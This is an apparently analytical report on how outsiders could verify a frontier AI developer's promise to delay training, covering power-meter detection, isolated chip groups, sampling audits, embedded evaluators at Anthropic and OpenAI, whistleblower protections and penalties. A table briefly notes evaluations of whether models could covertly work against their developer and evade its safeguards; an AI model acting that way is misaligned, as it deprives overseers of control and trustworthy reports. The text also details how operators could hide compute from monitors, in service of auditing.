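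The monitor that learns from permitted work depends on accurate recordings of that work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor flagged almost all idle time as suspicious, which an auditor would notice at once. But if the operator contaminated the recordings with training, the monitor could miss hidden runs without any sign of a fault. The auditor therefore has to supervise the recording and later run some known training to check that the monitor flags it, though Kimpson found that a contaminated monitor can sometimes pass this test.

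None of this evidence comes from a real frontier run. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, and the site-level study simulated a data centre's power draw. The site-level method detects a regular rhythm in that draw, but bulk testing of a model can produce the same rhythm, and equipment that smooths a site's power draw could hide it.

### From detecting training to measuring it

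A developer that promises to limit its training will usually still do some, so merely detecting training is of little use at a site where it is allowed. The auditor needs to know how much computing took place, and power consumption is a poor measure of that.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain why. An operation takes more or less energy depending on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. A dishonest operator could do its declared work cheaply, let the auditor assume that it was expensive, and use the difference for something else. Leaving aside uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, the energy limit is:

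hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose the declared work is 10^26 operations, each could take between 0.8 and 1.2 picojoules, and a hidden operation takes at least 0.8. The energy meter's readings could not rule out another 5 × 10^25 operations, if the chips had time to run them.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that, in the worst case, power-meter readings cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. It is a cautious upper bound, but they also found a schedule that would hide 0.41 times that capacity. The bound falls to 0.059 with the strictest additional checks, which include recomputing the declared work under the same operating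 conditions.

Even that would be too loose for many promises. If the same fraction applied to a million H100s running 16-bit arithmetic for six weeks, the auditor could not rule out a hidden run of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. Auditors can use power readings to support other evidence, but they cannot enforce a cap with power readings alone.

### Limiting the links between chips

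An operator could also make large training runs impractical on some of its chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates, while chips that serve customers mainly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code.

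The numbers are favourable. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s can perform only 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in six weeks, less than a hundredth of the compute needed for a 5 × 10^25 FLOP run. If the outside link carried 100 megabits a second, the group could still send out about three million tokens of text a second, at four bytes each. Sending a single copy of a trillion-parameter model through the same link, at one byte per parameter, would take 22 hours.

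Inference-only chips would build a similar restriction into the hardware. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus interview with two people who co-wrote an October 2026 proposal, describes chips that run existing models efficiently but would be impractical for training new ones. The proposal also requires manufacturers to stop making chips that can train models, which no developer can bring about alone.

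### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning needs a lot of inference, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task for the developer to score. Suppose generating them takes 80% of the compute in a run of 10^26 FLOP. A monitor that recognised every weight update would find 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, and the other 8 × 10^25 would look much like inference for customers.

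The two kinds of work can take place in different buildings. Attempts are text, which a slow link can carry easily, so a group of isolated chips could generate them for a training cluster elsewhere. The slow link would limit how often the group could receive updated weights, but researchers could keep using a slightly older version of the model between updates. Inference-only chips could also generate attempts, unless their makers set them to run only approved models, which the proposal allows for.

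*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable boundary for AI rules. Erben and colleagues would count inference towards a model's training total when it is part of the training procedure. That is the right rule, but no sensor can detect when it applies, because the same generated text might go to a customer or into the next training step.

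To tell them apart, the auditor has to follow the output, for example by comparing the text a site generates with the text it delivers. If a site generated 100 trillion tokens in a month and the developer billed customers for 70 trillion, the developer would have to explain the other 30 trillion. Some would be free use, safety testing or reasoning hidden from customers, so the developer would need separate records for each. A network tap at the edge of the site could confirm roughly how much text left the site, but not who read it.

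### What a willing company could adopt now

Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often substitute for missing technology. Two governments that distrust each other might never agree on a computer for recomputing each other's secret work, but a developer that wants to be believed can let an auditor set up a small cluster for this inside the developer's own data centre, so that the weights never leave.

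Before each large run, the developer could tell the auditor the run's planned size, calculated from both the hardware and the model. During the run, it could send the auditor hashes of the training data and of the model's saved versions. The auditor would wait until the run had finished to choose which segments to recompute. At the price Anthropic pays Nscale, renting 1,000 H100s for 44 days would cost about $2 million, assuming a kilowatt per chip. A company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute could afford that. However, recomputation at frontier scale would need some engineering, and the auditor would see very sensitive code.

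The developer could also keep its customer service on separate clusters with slow outside links. In the earlier example of a developer that had slowed down, customers and misuse classifiers used 62% of the chips, so the auditor could concentrate on the remaining 38%. Power meters would be more useful on the customer clusters than elsewhere, because any training there would break the rules. Until researchers have tested the meters at real sites, an alarm should lead to an inspection rather than an accusation. The developer could no longer move chips quickly between customers and research, which is a real drawback for a company such as Anthropic that treats its compute as one shared pool.

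Weight snapshots taken by the chips, and network taps that can confirm an entire workload, are not ready for this use. An appeal for more people to join the field, *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes technical demonstrations as still at an early stage and short of skilled people and funding. IFP recommends that government and industry create shared hardware testbeds and build one fully verifiable data centre. A developer could help by offering a few racks for such tests and letting outsiders try to defeat the monitors.

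For a short promise such as Anthropic's six-week delay, the most useful immediate step may be a simpler version of Shavit's sampling. The auditor would pick 85 random combinations of chip and hour from the whole period. The developer would have to show what each chip was doing then and let the auditor recompute some of the work. A hidden run that used 3.5% of the chip-hours would have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. Without secure logging in the chips, the developer could still try to disguise a hidden job as a legitimate one, but it would have to forge records that matched the network traffic, the electricity use and the recomputed results, and several of its engineers would probably know.

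## Placing evaluators inside the company and protecting staff who report

Meters and job logs can't show when a developer had planned to start a training run. People inside the company usually know, because they have booked chips and prepared data for a particular week. They can also find out why the date moved. If the chips and data were ready but the security team still had vulnerabilities to fix, the developer probably waited for safety reasons. If the chips came late, it had to wait anyway. An insider may also notice that the pretraining team has been working on a different model during the delay, or that a contractor has taken over the work.

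### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, an evaluation nonprofit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to see the unpublished information and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

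CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may tell them anything they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. According to Infobae, the six work under enforceable agreements that separate them from the rest of METR.

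Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the content. Anthropic seems to have compromised on this, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

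Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators, and METR is so far the only organisation in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

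To check a promise to slow down, METR's team would need compute records, supplier contracts and training schedules. None of the three exceptions covers these, although legal advice about a contract would be privileged. The team can probably see compute records, since Anthropic's explanation of why it gives evaluators deep access mentions compute among the things it can't publish. Access to contracts and schedules is less certain, because the team can see only what the risk teams can, and people who test models for deception have little reason to see supplier contracts or training schedules. Anthropic could settle the question by naming all three kinds of record in the agreement.

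### What METR found in eleven weeks

When Anthropic announced this arrangement, METR was already conducting a separate study at the company of how much AI is speeding up its research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not try out those models themselves. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

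METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The public evidence alone would therefore not justify much confidence in a doubling, and METR also relied on evidence it could not publish.

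METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight. An evaluator who relied mainly on staff impressions could have been badly misled.

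METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. So Anthropic could have promised in 2025 to keep its training compute growing no faster than before, kept that promise, and still doubled its pace.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It withheld material including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that the details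 are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

Even so, METR found a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that no outsider could have found. In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold,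 though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

The correction came in November, about three months after the report it corrected. A six-week delay would have been over by then.

### Could the same access have confirmed a pause?

METR could have confirmed part of Anthropic's promise to delay pretraining. Anthropic disclosed the delay on October 26, three days before METR's access ended, so METR was probably still inside the company when it decided. Zvi quotes METR as having seen forecasts of a future model's metrics, and an evaluator with that access could reasonably have asked when the next run was due to start. But METR's access ended before the original November start date. To confirm that nobody started the run anyway, an evaluator has to stay until the promised delay is over, as the embedded team can.

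METR also learned dates that the public would not otherwise have had. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training finished in July, August–September and September–October. METR also knew when some models became available to most employees. Product launches alone would not have revealed this activity. But these dates would be too coarse to check Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, because a small research team could have been using a model well before most employees got it.

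It would have been much harder for METR to show that no forbidden work had moved elsewhere. It studied compute figures that Anthropic provided rather than searching a complete job log. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. That check was the part of the study closest to an audit of compute shares. Without it, METR might have confirmed that Anthropic had postponed a particular run, but not that its researchers had slowed down.

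Redactions would weaken a check of this kind less than they weakened the study. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and "the run did not start before January 1" is a very high-level conclusion. Rivals would learn almost nothing from it about how Anthropic trains its models. The reason for a delay might be more sensitive, particularly if it involved an unrepaired security flaw, but METR could still say whether the records supported the company's explanation. During a promised delay, the embedded team could publish a short statement every two weeks on whether the run had started and whether Anthropic had refused it any records.

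### Six people, chosen by the company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His criticism is fair if six people must cover risks, incidents and safety practices across a whole company, but it is less convincing if they are checking a single promise. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks, which six full-time evaluators could complete in under five weeks, and the start date of one run should be easier to establish than a company's rate of progress. A full audit of how Anthropic uses its chips would need more people.

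The evaluators' independence is a more serious problem. Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step in making any commitment on pace verifiable. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR cannot play that role. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. During METR's study of Anthropic, one member of its team was discussing a job there, and declined the offer that followed. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

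METR's published findings count in its favour. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and poorly framed. METR's November findings were also unwelcome for a company about to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic may tolerate criticism of its analysis more easily than a finding that it broke a promise. METR has noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

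Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison supports the idea that outsiders can work inside a company for years and keep its commercial secrets, but not that METR has an examiner's power. A bank cannot choose its examiners or send them home, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, as Gyges points out. A company could reduce this problem by guaranteeing access for a fixed term and letting an outside body choose the replacement if an evaluator left. If the company ended access during a promised pause, others should treat the pause as unverified from that day.

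The right to criticise redactions partly resolves the dispute over trade secrets, because it prevents a company from quietly presenting a heavily edited assessment as complete. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, so the doubts about independence matter more when the redactions are extensive.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers the organisations good choices but the agreements well short of that pledge.

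| Evaluator | What it will assess | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader study of monitoring under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
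| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessments examine how models behave, so they would not show whether OpenAI had kept a promise to slow down. thezvi notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits which employees they can talk to. METR will see checkpoints and monitoring records from a very large run, but these are little help in finding a run that OpenAI has not declared.

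Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a paused run had continued on another cluster, and OpenAI refused to confirm it. Apollo would have to find records of the run or publish a statement that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, which few readers would know how to interpret.

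OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord. It may be right, because the accord requires only an independent external auditor or evaluator. The other signatories could meet that requirement with equally narrow agreements.

### Who would know about a hidden run

An evaluator can miss a project that nobody mentions, but a company can't train a large model without employees to assign the chips, prepare the data, repair failures and approve the spending. If each person who knew had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the probability of at least one report would be 87% with 40 people and 34% with eight. A company would pick people it trusted, which would lower both figures. A small group also offers less anonymity, since managers could easily guess which of eight people had reported it. The number of people who need to know will probably fall as AI agents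 take over more of the running of experiments.

California's SB 53 protects some staff who report problems. Covered employees may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A frontier developer may not forbid these reports by contract or punish employees for making them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This may well exclude the engineers who schedule jobs on a cluster and the accountants who pay for it, who are among the most likely to notice a hidden training run.

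California's general whistleblower law covers all kinds of employees, but only when they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law, and breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself illegal. The EU has the same gap. Its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but the Act does not require companies to keep their promises to slow down.

A company can bring its promise under these laws by putting it in certain documents. SB 53 forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is complying with its published safety framework. If the framework contained the promise, an employee who reported a secret run and a false claim of compliance would be reporting a violation of the Act. A prospectus has a similar effect. Anthropic told prospective investors that it had delayed pretraining, so an employee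 who knew this was untrue could report possible securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC rules forbid using a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report. Federal trade secrets law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

None of this clearly protects an employee who goes to a journalist, and it is uncertain whether one who tells an embedded evaluator is protected. Anthropic's staff may speak to METR's team as they would to a colleague, so sharing a concern with them should not breach confidentiality terms. But an evaluator from a nonprofit is not a government authority, and is not clearly one of the internal recipients that SB 53 lists.

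### Confidentiality and shares

Staff have reason to be cautious. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on a METR investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi warns that the dismissals could discourage others whether or not OpenAI was justified. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had already promised them far more.

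Shares give staff another reason to stay silent. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story. Even without such a clause, an employee with $4 million of stock would lose $600,000 if news of a broken promise cut the price by 15%. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, presumably because ownership could affect their judgement, but the employees best placed to notice a hidden training run usually own shares.

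The SEC can partly offset this. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. On a $20 million penalty, the award would be $2 million to $6 million. But a whistleblower may wait years for an award, and the SEC pays nothing if it decides that no securities law was broken.

A developer that wants others to believe its promise could also guarantee by contract that any employee or contractor may tell the embedded evaluators about a suspected breach, and that nobody will lose a job or vested shares for doing so in good faith. It would also have to let the evaluators interview staff without a manager present, as METR proposed the day before Anthropic's October announcement, and search the job logs for whatever an employee described. The evaluators could then publish what they found in the logs without revealing who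 had reported the suspected breach.

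## Attaching penalties to false reports and broken promises

Most of the laws that might apply punish a developer only for false reports, not for breaking a promise. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer started a large training run in December after promising to start none before January. If the developer announced the run on the day it began, it deceived nobody, and most of these laws would not punish it. They could apply if it kept reporting that no run had started.

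A company can also mislead people about a promise it kept, for example by presenting a late chip delivery as restraint.

### What the law can punish

The legal consequences depend largely on where the company publishes its promise.

| Where the promise appears | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | False report | Broken promise, truthfully reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Nobody, unless one of the laws below applies | None of its own | Only through other laws | Not normally |
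| Safety framework under SB 53 | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Yes | Yes, if the framework contains the promise |
| Securities filing | Investors and the SEC | For buyers in a share offering, their losses up to the offering price; the SEC can seek separate penalties | Yes, if it matters to investors | No |
| Statements to consumers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state authorities | At the FTC, usually no fine for a first offence, then about $53,000 for each breach of an order | Yes, if it matters to consumers | Possibly |
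| Information given under the EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes | Only if the Commission has made the promise binding |

SB 53 is the only one of these laws that clearly covers both false reports and broken promises. It requires a large developer to follow its own published framework and report truthfully on its compliance, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which can include those in a blog post, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), which reproduces the state code, still lists a maximum penalty of $1 million.

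However, a company can easily keep a promise out of the framework. Zvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appeared only in the policy would not be enforceable under the Act. The framework also doesn't have to cover models trained with 10^26 FLOP or less, which include most of Anthropic's 2026 models. For the Act to apply, a developer would have to state in the framework exactly which runs it was promising to delay.

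A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this rule would let a company drop its promise, start training the same day and tell the public a month later. A run of 10^27 FLOP at Colossus 2 would finish about two weeks before the announcement. To prevent this, the framework could state that any weakening takes effect only 60 days after publication. A company that ignored the notice period would then be breaking its own framework.

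Congress might override the Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal to stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models."

Dean and Larsen recommend that developers first put their compute reports in the SB 53 framework, then move them as soon as possible to a document that carries real liability, such as their financial disclosures. They expect companies would then check their figures more carefully, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't lying.

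Securities cases can involve much larger sums. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Tech Trenches puts Anthropic's offering at $81 billion. If the price fell 5% below the offering price because a statement turned out to be false, the buyers could claim about $4 billion. For statements made after the offering, investors normally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

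But investors may not lose anything when a company breaks a promise to slow down. If it emerged that a developer had secretly trained a better model during a pause, its share price might rise. The SEC could still seek a penalty, but investors would have no losses to recover. Putting a promise in a filing also doesn't oblige the company to keep it. A stated intention is false only if the company did not hold it at the time. If Anthropic had changed its mind in December and promptly disclosed the change, starting the run early would not have made its October prospectus untrue.

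Consumer law offers a closer precedent. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has treated companies that broke their own published privacy policies as deceiving their customers, even though the companies made those promises voluntarily. It usually begins by obtaining an order that forbids further violations. Breaking an order can lead to large fines, such as the $5 billion Facebook paid in 2019. The FTC can also demand more than money, as it did in 2021 when it made the photo app Everalbum delete models it had built from users' pictures. To apply this approach to a scaling promise, the FTC would have to show that the promise affected consumers' choices. That would be difficult, because someone who uses Claude to write code may not care when Anthropic starts training its successor.

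### Europe's duties to notify and document

The EU AI Act gives regulators much of the information that someone checking a scaling promise would want. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and that the notice must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated. Developers allocate compute in advance, according to the Act's explanatory text (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*), so the notice can be due before training begins.

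Such a notice could give the Commission dated evidence of a planned run, which outsiders lacked when Anthropic announced its delay. But the notice does not have to include a start date, and the Commission publishes only a list of the models. Further training does not make a model count as new, so a developer could do much more training without a new notice. The developer must also document the FLOP used, the training time and the energy consumed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

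A developer that gives the Commission misleading information, deliberately or through negligence, can face the full 3% fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for such failures at 1%, but the European Commission's *Article 101* page, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026, sets a single 3% maximum for all the violations it covers.

The Act does not generally require developers to keep voluntary promises. Under *Article 93*, though, a developer can offer measures to reduce a systemic risk during a formal dialogue, and the European Commission can make that offer binding. A delay to protect model weights from theft might qualify. Christoph compares the process to competition cases in which companies offer remedies to end an investigation. Article 101 doesn't mention breaches of these commitments, so the Commission would probably have to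 argue that a breach infringed the Act more generally.

The European Commission has had its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, but considers technical discussions with companies its first tool. Christoph warned in May that the unit supervising the most advanced models was small for its task, and cited a recommendation to give the EU's supervisors of general-purpose models at least 160 staff by 2030.

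### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will keep its promise if the penalty it expects is larger than what it would gain by breaking it:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

A hypothetical developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, roughly what Anthropic would earn in 2026 if its fourth quarter matched its third. If breaking a promise lets it release a model six weeks early, and that brings in an extra $100 million of profit a week, it gains $600 million.

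| Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at 10% detection | At 50% detection | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, for one violation of SB 53 | $100,000 | $500,000 | No chance is high enough |
| $1.5 billion, 3% of turnover under the EU AI Act | $150 million | $750 million | More than 40% |

The developer would earn back the SB 53 fine in less than two hours. The Act does not define what counts as a single violation, so the Attorney General might try to count each day of a six-week breach separately. That would raise the maximum fine to $42 million, which is still only 7% of the gain.

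The EU's maximum fine would deter this breach at a 50% chance of detection but not at 10%. The regulator must also prove the case. If it proved half the cases it detected, a 50% chance of detection would mean only a 25% chance of a fine, and the expected penalty would drop to $375 million. Fines also seldom reach the maximum, and the law requires the Commission to keep them proportionate. The maximum is based on turnover in the previous financial year, which favors fast-growing companies. If a company's revenue had grown tenfold since then, the maximum would be 0.3% of its current turnover.

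The gain could also be far larger than $600 million. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, values the company at about $1.5 trillion at its share offering. If breaking a promise raised the value of a developer that size by 1%, the developer would gain $15 billion, ten times the EU's maximum fine in the example. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes penalties based on global revenue that increase with each violation. These would be clearly better than a fixed $1 million penalty, but a company that believed it was about to win the race might still break its promise and pay the penalty.

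Penalties also affect whether a company that has already broken its promise admits it. If it confesses, it pays the penalty for the breach. If it lies and someone finds out, it pays for both the breach and the lie. Honesty is cheaper only if:

chance of detection × (penalty for the breach + penalty for the lie) > penalty for the breach

SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum penalty for breaking a promise and for lying about it. If a company caught lying pays both penalties in full, lying costs less on average than admitting the breach whenever the chance of detection is below 50%. At a 10% chance, the penalty for the lie would have to be more than nine times the penalty for the breach to make lying cost more. A law meant to encourage accurate reports should therefore punish false ones much more severely than breaches that companies admit.

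### Sanctions without a regulator

A developer could agree to penalties without a new law. No frontier developer appears to have done so for a scaling promise, but some of the necessary arrangements already exist for other purposes.

| Sanction | What exists for AI companies | What a scaling promise would need |
|---|---|---|
| Money held by a third party | No known example | A deposit, and an auditor whose finding releases it |
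| Contract that others can enforce | Agreements with evaluators about access and publication | Someone with the right to sue over the limit itself |
| Suspension by a cloud provider | Providers can usually suspend customers who break their terms of use | A clause that treats a breach of the promise the same way |
| Executive pay | US-listed companies must recover some bonuses after certain accounting errors | Forfeiture when an auditor confirms a breach |
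| Withdrawable certificate | ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, which Anthropic met in January 2025 | A standard that covers the pace of development |

A deposit is the easiest penalty to match to the gain from breaking the promise. To outweigh a gain of $600 million, it would have to exceed $1.2 billion if the chance of detection were 50%, or $6 billion if it were 10%. An honest developer would get the deposit back, so its costs would be low. Even if it borrowed the $1.2 billion at 9%, the rate on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom, it would pay about $12 million in interest over six weeks. If the developer broke the promise, the money should go to a charity or the public treasury, because an auditor or rival that stood to receive it would have a reason to find a breach.

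A contract needs firmer language than companies have used so far. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that signatories of the White House Accord wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt controls. A former member of the staff that negotiates foreign-investment agreements calls these words unfalsifiable and prefers "will" or "shall". The size of the payment also matters, because US courts often refuse to enforce one that punishes a party instead of compensating someone for a loss. For example, a nonprofit suing over an early training run would struggle to show a loss of $1.2 billion.

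Suspending a developer's access to chips would hurt it directly, since it needs them to profit from the breach. But the provider may not want to act. At third-quarter rates, SpaceX would lose about $2.3 billion in rent if it cut Anthropic off for six weeks and couldn't find another customer. If Amazon or Google cut Anthropic off, they would also hurt a company they partly own, and Google would be unlikely to suspend its own AI division.

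A penalty taken from executives' pay falls on the people who make the decision. It would need to be large, though, because an executive with $1 billion of shares gains $10 million from every 1% rise in the share price. Losing a certificate would matter mainly if customers or insurers required one.

### The case for blocking training

A developer that pays a fine still has the model. A regulator could remove most of the gain from a breach if it could forbid the company to train or use the model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground. He proposed that outside testers examine large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release if the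 risk was unacceptable.

Amodei previously supported only transparency laws, because he thought rules written too early would impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers. He says he now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, partly because of the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that his November essay extends the power beyond release to training and use inside the company. A government agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. According to Hot Air, the agency could block a model that lacked those safeguards even if the danger was not imminent, and Amodei prefers this to limits on compute. Blocking a model before release makes sense because thieves can steal an unreleased model and the company can use it to build a successor.

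Amodei also argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage Tech Trenches quotes. He doesn't think lawsuits are enough on their own either. In a passage Zvi quotes, Amodei writes that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the regulations.

The power would not automatically enforce a company's own promise, because the agency would judge a model by the legal threshold. A developer that broke its promise by starting a run six weeks early could continue if its safeguards were adequate. The agency would also have to find out about the run. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban did not cover underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Developers could notify a US agency of planned runs,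 as they do in Europe, but finding an undeclared run would require the same chip counts, logs and insiders as checking a voluntary promise.

Anthropic's draft bill was much narrower than Amodei's essay. Under the draft described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only if the model posed an imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. An early training run would hardly ever meet that test.

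*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that some ideas, including those on pacing, were too new to be in the draft. Zvi reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and is not persuaded. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Tech Trenches found no bill text or sponsor for Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period.

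### Established firms, politics and silence

Many critics think such a law would protect the companies that ask for it. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence the standards more easily than new competitors. Amodei replies that the regulation he supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies.

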